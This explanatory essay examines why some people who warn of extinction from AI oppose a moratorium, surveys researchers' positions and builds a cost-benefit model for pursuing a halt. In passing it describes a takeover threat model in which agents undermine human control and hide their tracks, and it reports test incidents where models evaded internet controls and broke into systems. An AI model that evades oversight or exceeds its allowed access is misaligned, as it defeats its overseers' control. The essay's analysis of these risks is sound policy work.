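# Warning of extinction from AI while opposing a moratorium

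## Who warns of extinction from AI, and which of them want to stop building it?

Since 2023, a number of leading AI researchers and company heads have warned that AI could kill all or nearly all people. Some of them want a moratorium, meaning a halt imposed by law or treaty for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Others oppose a moratorium, and many of these are still building the systems that worry them.

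The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on how to train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Coxon considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected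 to private companies making a decision of this size alone. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the first post, according to the time stamps in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger stayed in his job, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote, in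 a personal capacity, that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

Many people find this baffling. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, writes that anyone who accepts the warning will naturally ask whether the people still building at full speed are some kind of death cult. Stanciuc gives a kinder explanation, that everyone involved seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least.

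But Hubinger neither asked for a moratorium nor rejected one in the post. Keeping a job at an AI company is different from opposing a moratorium, which is a view about what governments should do. An employee could want a treaty now and keep working until there is one. The trap Stanciuc describes explains why a person might not stop alone, but it isn't by itself a reason to oppose a rule that stops everyone at once.

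### What they are afraid of

Paul Christiano led alignment at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the feared sequence of events step by step.

The scenario starts when AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, which then develop their own successors. This is called recursive self-improvement. Christiano thinks six months of it might yield more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He believes the result would be superintelligence. Companies also train their AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.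 These agents could end up pursuing goals that were only correlated with reward during training. They could undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks to achieve those goals. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment than they have now, Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and warns that "most people could die".

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, discussed how software could kill people in TIME in October. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he argued that four skills would be enough: hacking, to move between computers; persuasion, to get people to act on the system's behalf; concealing its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many copies or agents. His point is that these are very close to skills that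 companies deliberately train for.

The evidence so far concerns events much smaller than extinction. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits, who regards the events so far as security incidents of a type his profession knows how to work on. Hubinger would probably agree about the present. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, notes that Hubinger rates the danger from existing models as low. He is warning about systems that nobody has built yet, so the break-ins can support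 his warning only as early signs.

### What "10%" claims

A figure like Hubinger's expresses how strongly one person believes something. There are no past cases to base it on, and it usually does not come from a model either. Christiano says his numbers convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and he does not claim they are "precise or stable estimates". Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, but explains in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he is "not claiming precision". He gives that figure because several basic disputes about AI remain open.

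The estimates also cover different events and periods. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years, which would come to a little over 1% a year if spread evenly. Christiano's September figures, 4% over one year and 15% over three, are for a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which some or even most people might survive. Together they imply close to 6% for each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, a large increase in ten weeks even allowing for the change of wording. This 10% does not agree with Hubinger's, because it covers a tenth of the time and a less final event.

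Some warnings are conditional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about extinction from AI for longer than most, holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". An overall estimate such as Irving's or Hubinger's also depends on how likely it is that the technology stalls or governments step in. Two people could therefore agree entirely with MIRI's claim and still give overall figures of 10% and 80%.

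The same person may also give different estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's long statement of its case, quotes two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. In a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the wording of the question seems to have been enough to double the estimate. The typical answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

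The figures are still good enough to separate people who think the danger is negligible from people who think it is enormous, and for some purposes only the order of magnitude matters. For example, the mathematician Tim Gowers, who does not know how worried to be, points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of one percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But the figures don't show how much any particular policy would reduce the risk.

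### The kinds of halt

People use the word "pause" for policies that differ in what they stop and whom they bind. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" for the general ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. A general term is useful because a person can support one of these policies and oppose another.

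In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops while the rest carry on. The strict version is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Buterin describes it as the view that an employee who thinks a company is recklessly building something that might end the world should quit at once and tell the media and governments why. Others apply the same idea to whole companies. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a softer version in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped its training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others do not follow its example. Neither version is a moratorium, because no outside authority enforces it.

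A national law binds every developer in the country that passes it, but none abroad. Two days after Coxon's posts, Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the US senator Bernie Sanders would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The pause would go much further than the ban because it would stop the ordinary improvement of today's models. A ban on superintelligence alone would let that improvement continue up to a limit, which the law would have to define and somebody would have to measure.

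A treaty could answer the objection that a halt in one place hands the lead to another, if rival countries joined and complied with it. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, responded to the Anthropic posts by calling for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligent AI. Such a treaty might ban that development or only set terms for it.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in which they asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Both supporters and opponents of a moratorium could sign it.

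Christiano's proposal falls between these. He sits on the board of an AI company, and he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his argument that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of its development, after which the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Constantin quotes him as saying of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

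In the autumn of 2026, failure to distinguish these policies led to a long quarrel among people who mostly agree about the danger. The essayist Scott Alexander published an attack on SURA, objecting to people who campaign mainly or only for companies to stop on their own. He still supports a global pause, though his title could suggest otherwise, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in a hostile reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

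### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The leading labs did not stop. Some researchers whose work was cited in the letter objected to how it was used.

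Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement. As quoted by Bensinger and colleagues, it said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, which is presumably why people who could not have agreed on one were able to sign it.

The third statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, came in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first letter had set a minimum period, whereas this prohibition would never end if the conditions were never met. But it covered only superintelligence, not other AI research.

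Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent academics in the field, signed all three. The heads of the leading companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed the sentence about extinction but neither of the calls to stop development. Hinton signed all but the first letter. His reason in 2023 was that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not, and it would be very hard to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, refused to sign the first letter for nearly the opposite reason, because it asked for far too little. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence of what someone thinks about a moratorium.

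### Where people stood at the end of 2026

Irving warns of extinction from AI and wants a halt to building it. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before his years in government. In an essay in TIME, he argues that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, that experts will not settle their disputes in time, and that we should pause now. He sees the uncertainty as a reason to pause rather than wait for more evidence, because he expects that evidence to arrive after the last chance to act on it.

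MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is more certain of the danger. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban, and his *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) argues for immediate action. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace writes that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

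Others doubt the warning itself. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The psychologist Steven Pinker has listed reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) replied at length, and rather angrily, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. The puzzle of why someone would warn of extinction but oppose a moratorium hardly arises for these doubters, since they see no extinction-level risk for a moratorium to prevent.

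But Ball's explanation does not fit everyone who warns. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presents the letter partly as a reply to the suspicion that such warnings are industry hype. Terence Tao supports the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with AI companies. Mathematicians have no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would be hostile, but they have watched AI systems improve at work they understand very well.

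Amodei is the most prominent of those who warn of extinction but reject a moratorium. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, he said in September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". He also published a plan to keep building, and in November he rejected a moratorium.

People who warn of extinction but oppose a moratorium are harder to find outside the companies. Hinton was the best-known example. He had just left Google when he explained that he feared extinction but had not signed the 2023 letter because he thought a halt was unworkable. In 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He may have changed his mind about whether a halt could work, or he may have found a narrower ban easier to support than a stop to all large training runs.

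The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the worry about extinction from AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a working paper of early 2026, he considered only the interests of people now alive, most of whom will otherwise die of ordinary causes but might live far longer if superintelligence went well. On many of his assumptions, they should accept even a high risk of catastrophe, and the best course is to reach superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This counts against an early or long moratorium, but not against a short one late in the process.

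A less established writer, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026), makes a related case in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. Wolajacy accepts a moderate risk of extinction and fears that a pause would become permanent, because investment drives much of the present progress and investors who are scared off will be slow to come back. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than the risk of building it. Grace finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

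Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, written for an economics newsletter with sponsorship from the AI firm Mechanize, argues that if the leading AI companies paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would then take more risks, because precautions take money and time that only a company with a lead can spare. Decker only partly fits the group that warns of extinction but opposes a moratorium. He accepts that AI could someday kill everyone, perhaps with biological weapons or by faking a nuclear attack, but sees no realistic way for it to happen within the next three years. His argument also assumes that the leaders stop alone, so it does not apply to a moratorium that stops the companies behind them too.

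## Does a high risk of extinction imply a moratorium?

A warning that AI may kill everyone is a claim about what could happen if nobody intervenes. The case for a moratorium needs four more premises: a halt would lower the risk; an attempt to get one has a fair chance of success; a failed attempt would not leave people much worse off than if nobody had tried; and losing any benefits the technology would have brought during the halt is acceptable.

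Speakers often leave such premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and had two people check a sample. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated more than nine in ten of their factual claims but left out about a third of their causal claims. Guests who disagreed about extinction disagreed mostly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated and Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, yet both regard extinction as unacceptable. They were arguing about how dangerous AI is, not about whether to halt it. But the argument "it is dangerous, so stop" also leaves out a causal claim, that stopping would work.

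### A condition for pursuing a moratorium

Let p be the probability of extinction if nobody attempts a moratorium, m the probability if a moratorium holds, and f the probability if an attempt fails. Let q be the probability that an attempt succeeds. Let c be the benefits that people forgo if the moratorium holds, measured in the same units as the risks. If c is 0.02, the delay is as bad as two extra percentage points of extinction risk.

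With no attempt, the expected loss is p. With an attempt, it is q(m + c) + (1 − q)f. The attempt is worthwhile when the second figure is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

q(f − m − c) > f − p

The right-hand side is the harm a failed attempt does. The bracket on the left is how much better success is than failure, after subtracting the harm from delay. If the bracket is positive, the break-even value of q is (f − p) / (f − m − c).

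Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 20% if no one attempts a moratorium, 8% under a moratorium and 23% after a failed attempt, and that delay does no harm. The break-even chance of success is then 0.03 / 0.15, or 20%, so on these numbers anyone who thinks a moratorium has a better chance than that should pursue one. If the delay does as much harm as 2 percentage points of extinction risk, the break-even chance rises to about 23%. The table gives these and other cases, all with invented numbers.

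| Case | p | m | f | c | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs nothing | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Delay has a small cost | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Every risk is 0.30 higher | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Halt removes 60% of a smaller risk | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Halt removes 60% of a larger risk | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Delay has a large cost | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.20 | None: not worthwhile even if certain |

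If a failed attempt does no harm, f equals p and the right-hand side is zero, so any chance of success is enough, provided the halt is worth having. If success is certain, the condition becomes p > m + c.

The figure for p already assumes that people spend their time on something else, where campaigners might push for rules on testing and researchers might work on alignment. If a campaign for a moratorium took them away from more useful work and then failed, f would be higher than p for that reason alone. A failed attempt could also raise the risk by intensifying a race, or lower it by frightening governments into milder measures.

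### When the level of risk matters

The third row of the table has a far higher risk than the second but the same threshold, because adding 0.30 to p, m and f doesn't change the differences between them. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore make the same decision as someone who puts it at 20%, if they agree on how many percentage points a halt would cut from the risk and how many a failure would add. This makes sense if the extra 30 points come from dangers that the moratorium would not reduce, such as a secret military project that carries on regardless.

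Often, though, it is more natural to assume that a halt removes a share of the risk rather than a fixed number of points. In the first example it removed 60%. If it also removes 60% of a 50% risk, it saves 30 points instead of 12. With c fixed at 0.02 and failure still adding 0.03, the break-even chance falls from 0.43 at a risk of 10% to 0.10 at a risk of 50%. Someone with Irving's estimate would pursue a moratorium with a one-in-four chance of holding, but someone who put the risk at 10% would not. At a risk of 3%, even a certain moratorium would fail the test, because it would save 1.8 points and lose two.

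Part of this effect comes from keeping the harm of failure fixed. If a failed attempt instead multiplies the risk by 1.15, the threshold falls only from 0.27 at a risk of 10% to 0.21 at a risk of 50%. If c is also zero, the threshold stays at 0.20 however large the risk is. So a higher p strengthens the case for a moratorium only to the extent that the loss from delay (c) or the damage from failure doesn't grow in proportion.

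### What a halt would cost people now alive

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of people now alive, gives a way to estimate c. For these people, he argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

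His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. He supposes that superintelligence could allow medicine to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so that people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%.

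That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people care less about the distant future and discount it at 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years and 40 are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls to roughly 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, it would rise to about 72%.

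The model also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk could represent the share of people who die, as well as the chance that everyone dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would pass if the other three lived 1,400 years each, since the average would be 42 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. His later models add an aversion to gambling with one's life, which makes longer waits worthwhile.

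For a moratorium the relevant comparison is between launching now and launching later. Bostrom has one person in 40 dying each year until launch. If launch comes after t years, with a risk m at that point, the expected years of life are:

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − m)

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second counts the years after launch for those who are still alive to see it. The value of c is the number of years an immediate launch at the same risk would give, minus the sum of these two parts, divided by the 1,400 years that extinction would take away. With m at 0.08, c is about 0.02 for a one-year halt, 0.10 for a five-year halt and 0.20 for a ten-year halt. The small and large values of c in the table therefore correspond to halts of a year and a decade in this model. A moratorium that was certain to hold and cut the risk from 20% to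 8% would be worth having if it lasted less than about six years.

But the model probably overstates the harm of short halts. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is three quarters of one per cent of the world's people. The model's death rate of one in 40 a year is more than three times as high. Bostrom chose that rate because it gives the right average remaining lifetime, but most people alive today are fairly young and will not die soon. The gap closes over several decades as they grow old. With the actual number of deaths, the loss from a one-year halt is about 0.006, and from a ten-year halt 0.06 or 0.07. The ten-year moratorium, which failed the test at any chance of success, would then pass if its chance of holding were better than about one in three.

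A permanent halt, however, would be nearly as bad for people now alive, in this accounting, as extinction, because they would get their 40 years and lose the other 1,360. If a one-year moratorium had even a 5% chance of becoming permanent, the break-even chance of success in the example would rise from 0.23 to about 0.35. Wolajacy's fear that a pause would never end can therefore be a stronger argument against a moratorium than the harm from a year's delay.

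### When Bostrom would pause

In a second model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year and looks for the best launch date. He finds that waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the lower risk outweighs the harm from that year's deaths. When the risk is 20%, another year has to lower it by a little under two percentage points to be worth the wait.

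According to the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. In the second case, the risk is still about 19% at launch, but by then it is falling too slowly to justify the deaths that occur during further delay. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best delays for the same starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If safety work achieves nothing, it is best to launch at once even at a risk of 95%, but never to launch at 99%.

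Even with no weight on future generations, a long delay is the best option in the model when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not very fast. Someone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting and rejects any delay must think either that the risk is fairly low or that more time would do little to reduce it.

He then drops the assumption that safety research always goes at the same speed. Before AGI exists (AI with abilities as general as a person's, which he treats together with superintelligence), researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it in their research. He supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier speed for five years before becoming very slow. In one case, AGI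 arrives in five years and safety improves by 10% a year until then. The best pause after arrival is under four months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and about 16 months if it would carry a 50% risk.

Bostrom summarizes the model's advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the model implies that they often should, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. In the same scenario, with a 20% risk today, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise be. With an 80% risk there is no such hurry, and the best launch date is three years after AGI arrives.

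He assumes the rates of safety progress rather than deriving them from evidence. If researchers made their fastest safety progress on today's models, or if an AGI could hide its faults from the people studying it, there would be no basis for the advice to hurry first and pause later.

In one version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers can test it, and launch depends on the results. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait by two years because good results justify an earlier launch. A moratorium could respond to results in this way only if it ended when a system met stated conditions rather than on a fixed date, and Bostrom doubts that anyone would manage to write those conditions precisely enough.

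The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and those who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people do. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. He accepts that people would lose much less by waiting if effective anti-ageing treatments came from some other source. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years' time might be best. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his case for haste depends on that likelihood.

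He says none of this implies a particular policy by itself. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a push for one, could backfire, and they affect different terms of the condition. If governments ignored the call and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave the warning would lose credibility, which would raise f. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, which would raise m. A short halt might become permanent, which would raise c.

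In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader who commented on the paper predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison as a reason to speed up and forget the qualifications. Bostrom replied that he would not defend concern only for existing people as the correct view, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately.

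### If future generations count

More than 20 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, whenever they occur. If each of the roughly 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. This looks like a reason to settle them as quickly as possible.

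He draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small part of the future's possible value, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of that value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For this utilitarian, a one-year halt loses about a billionth of the future's value, so c is effectively zero.

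The 2003 paper is consistent with the 2026 one. It already says that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance the risk that those people will die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. The two papers address different questions, and their values of c for the same one-year halt differ by a factor of millions.

But a value of zero for c would not be enough to justify a moratorium. In the example, it only lowers the break-even chance from 0.23 to 0.20. The argument from future generations matters much more for long halts, which do great harm to people now alive, than for short ones. It also doesn't make a moratorium more likely to hold. Multiplying the value of survival by a trillion increases the harm from a failed attempt as much as the benefit from a successful one.

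The fear of a permanent halt also remains an objection to a moratorium. Bostrom counts as an existential risk anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A ban that kept humanity from ever building superintelligence might do the second. If so, a moratorium with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would have a break-even chance of about 0.29 in the example, even if delay caused no other loss.

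On this view, waiting is also risky, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AGI against the danger of waiting. People should launch once another year of safety work would improve the chance of surviving the launch by no more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that chance were 0.1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year improved the odds by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who wanted to survive themselves should accept an even higher risk.

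### Barnett's argument against delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI firm Mechanize, wants AI development to go faster. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, so he is not among those who warn of extinction while opposing a moratorium. But his argument about the harms of delay doesn't depend on those views, and someone who expects a much higher risk could also use it.

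Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, objects first that *Astronomical Waste* was about events that would end all intelligent life, such as a huge asteroid impact. AI systems that killed everyone would survive, and they would probably build their own civilisation and might spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would kill eight billion people but would not leave the universe empty, so he argues that the 10^23 potential lives should not be counted as part of the loss.

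The comparison is then between living people AI might kill and living people it might save. Barnett adds that any system capable enough to kill everyone, for instance by inventing new molecular machinery, would also be capable enough to transform medicine. He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in that decade.

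Both verdicts are right, although the figure of a billion deaths is too high. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years from all causes. Gowers's figure implies that one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million deaths. The hard cases lie between the two examples. Suppose a five-year halt would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The deaths caused by the delay would be equivalent to slightly more than ten points of risk at Bostrom's death rate, and about three points at the actual rate. A supporter of AI who thinks the risk is 20% can't settle this case just by pointing out that people would die because of the delay.

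One reply to the argument about replacement is that a civilisation of AI systems might be worth much less than a human one, because the systems might not be conscious or might fill the universe with things nobody would value. Barnett thinks the first worry confuses being conscious with being made of biological material. But this reply doesn't depend on certainty about either point. Even if a civilisation of AI systems were worth 99% as much as a human one, the loss would be equivalent to 1% of 10^23 lives, which is more than a hundred billion times the number of people now alive.

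Barnett's better answer is that nobody can predict effects on that scale. Someone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future has to show that the delay would permanently change that future, rather than just postpone a transition to AI control that will happen anyway. He points out that people would laugh at such a claim about housing policy. Supporters of a halt can respond that alignment is different, because its purpose is to settle what lasting and powerful systems will pursue. It is uncertain whether a few years of research would achieve that, and anyone who doubts it also doubts that a halt would lower the risk at all. That doubt concerns m, and it matters just as much to someone who cares only about people alive today.

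Barnett also argues that technologies become safe through use. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia improved because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is also a claim that a halt would not lower m. It fits accidents that people survive and can learn from. Yampolskiy, in the argument that Koçak and colleagues analysed, says that people can recover from a failure of computer security but not from extinction. Ordinary use could still expose lesser faults in time, so the two arguments conflict only if weaker systems would show no sign of the fatal fault.

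Other critics dispute how much people would lose from a halt. A reader of Barnett suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while slowing the general systems that cause the worry. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on much more than research, including factories and supply chains, so general agents able to do many kinds of human work would help far more. He added that these agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects economic growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, as people find new uses for existing systems. If that is right, a halt would give up only the difference between fast and even faster progress, and c would be smaller than any estimate that compares superintelligence with today's medicine.

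Some people reject the comparison because they see a moral difference between exposing eight billion people to a danger they never agreed to and failing to save some of them from disease. On that view, a company may not take the gamble even if the expected number of lives favours it. Barnett instead sees the moral problem in a moratorium, since it uses force to stop people from developing something that could save lives. Expected values can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what wrongs people and not about how many would die.

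Another objection uses Barnett's own kind of arithmetic. Suppose people adopt the rule that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces extinction risk by more than one percentage point. They would then accept a 1% risk every year to avoid waiting, and the chance of extinction would be 63% after 100 years and over 99% after 500. They would also lose most of the extra lifespan that was supposed to justify the rule. People with a death rate of 0.07% a year live for 1,400 years on average, but adding a 1% annual risk of extinction reduces that to about 93.

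The natural defence is that people would take this risk only once. If superintelligence went well, it might remove most other dangers, and nobody who hoped to live for 1,000 years would keep accepting a 1% risk every year. This defence is sound if there is only one dangerous launch, but weaker if each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one and each step carries a new risk, as in the recursive self-improvement that Christiano fears. Anyone who opposes a moratorium because of the harm delay would do therefore needs a reason to expect the risks to stop, or a limit on the total risk they will accept.

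### Which beliefs would be incoherent

By this test, a person's position is incoherent if their own values for p, m, f, q and c satisfy the condition and they still oppose pursuing a moratorium. The test doesn't show whether those values are right, so someone who believes that a halt would raise the risk can be consistent even if they are badly mistaken.

Suppose that someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, that a binding halt would reduce this to 8%, that the delay would do little harm and that a failed campaign would do none. They oppose a moratorium because governments will never agree to one. This is incoherent unless they think the chance of agreement is exactly zero, because a small chance of a large benefit is worth pursuing when failure does no harm. To be consistent, they would also have to claim that trying would do damage or take effort away from something better.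 Hinton's reason for not signing the 2023 letter, that a halt was unworkable, concerns only the chance of achieving one. That is enough to explain why he did not sign, but someone who opposed the demand for a halt would need a further reason.

A useful question for opponents is whether they would accept a moratorium that every leading country had already agreed to and that was certain to hold. The chance of success and the harm of failure would then no longer matter, only whether p is greater than m + c. Someone who accepts the numbers in the last example must say yes. Otherwise, they must think that the halt would do less for safety than they had claimed, or that the delay would do more harm. An executive who would welcome such an agreement but won't campaign for it may be consistent, but it is inconsistent to say that only the race prevents a halt and also reject an agreement that would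 end the race.

It is also incoherent to believe both that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that we would lose a great deal by delaying it, because the benefits arrive only if the launch goes well. If the risk would still be 90% after a one-year halt, the loss from the halt in Bostrom's model is less than 0.002. People who think the danger is that great can still oppose a moratorium, but they need a reason other than the benefits lost to delay.

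A similar problem arises for people who say that alignment research needs more time but that a halt would not reduce the risk. They can hold both views if they think a halt would also stop the research, for example by denying researchers the frontier models they need to study. Without some such explanation, it is hard to see why the extra time provided by a halt would not help.

The condition applies to supporters of a moratorium too. With the first set of illustrative numbers, someone who gave the attempt only a 10% chance of success would expect it to raise the overall risk from 20% to 21.5%. A 20% risk is terrible, but it would not justify an attempt that they expect to increase the risk.

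Few people could put a single number on each of the five terms. If the break-even chance is 0.23 and someone thinks the real chance could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, they can support or oppose a moratorium without contradicting themselves.

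## Does a race make stopping useless or dangerous?

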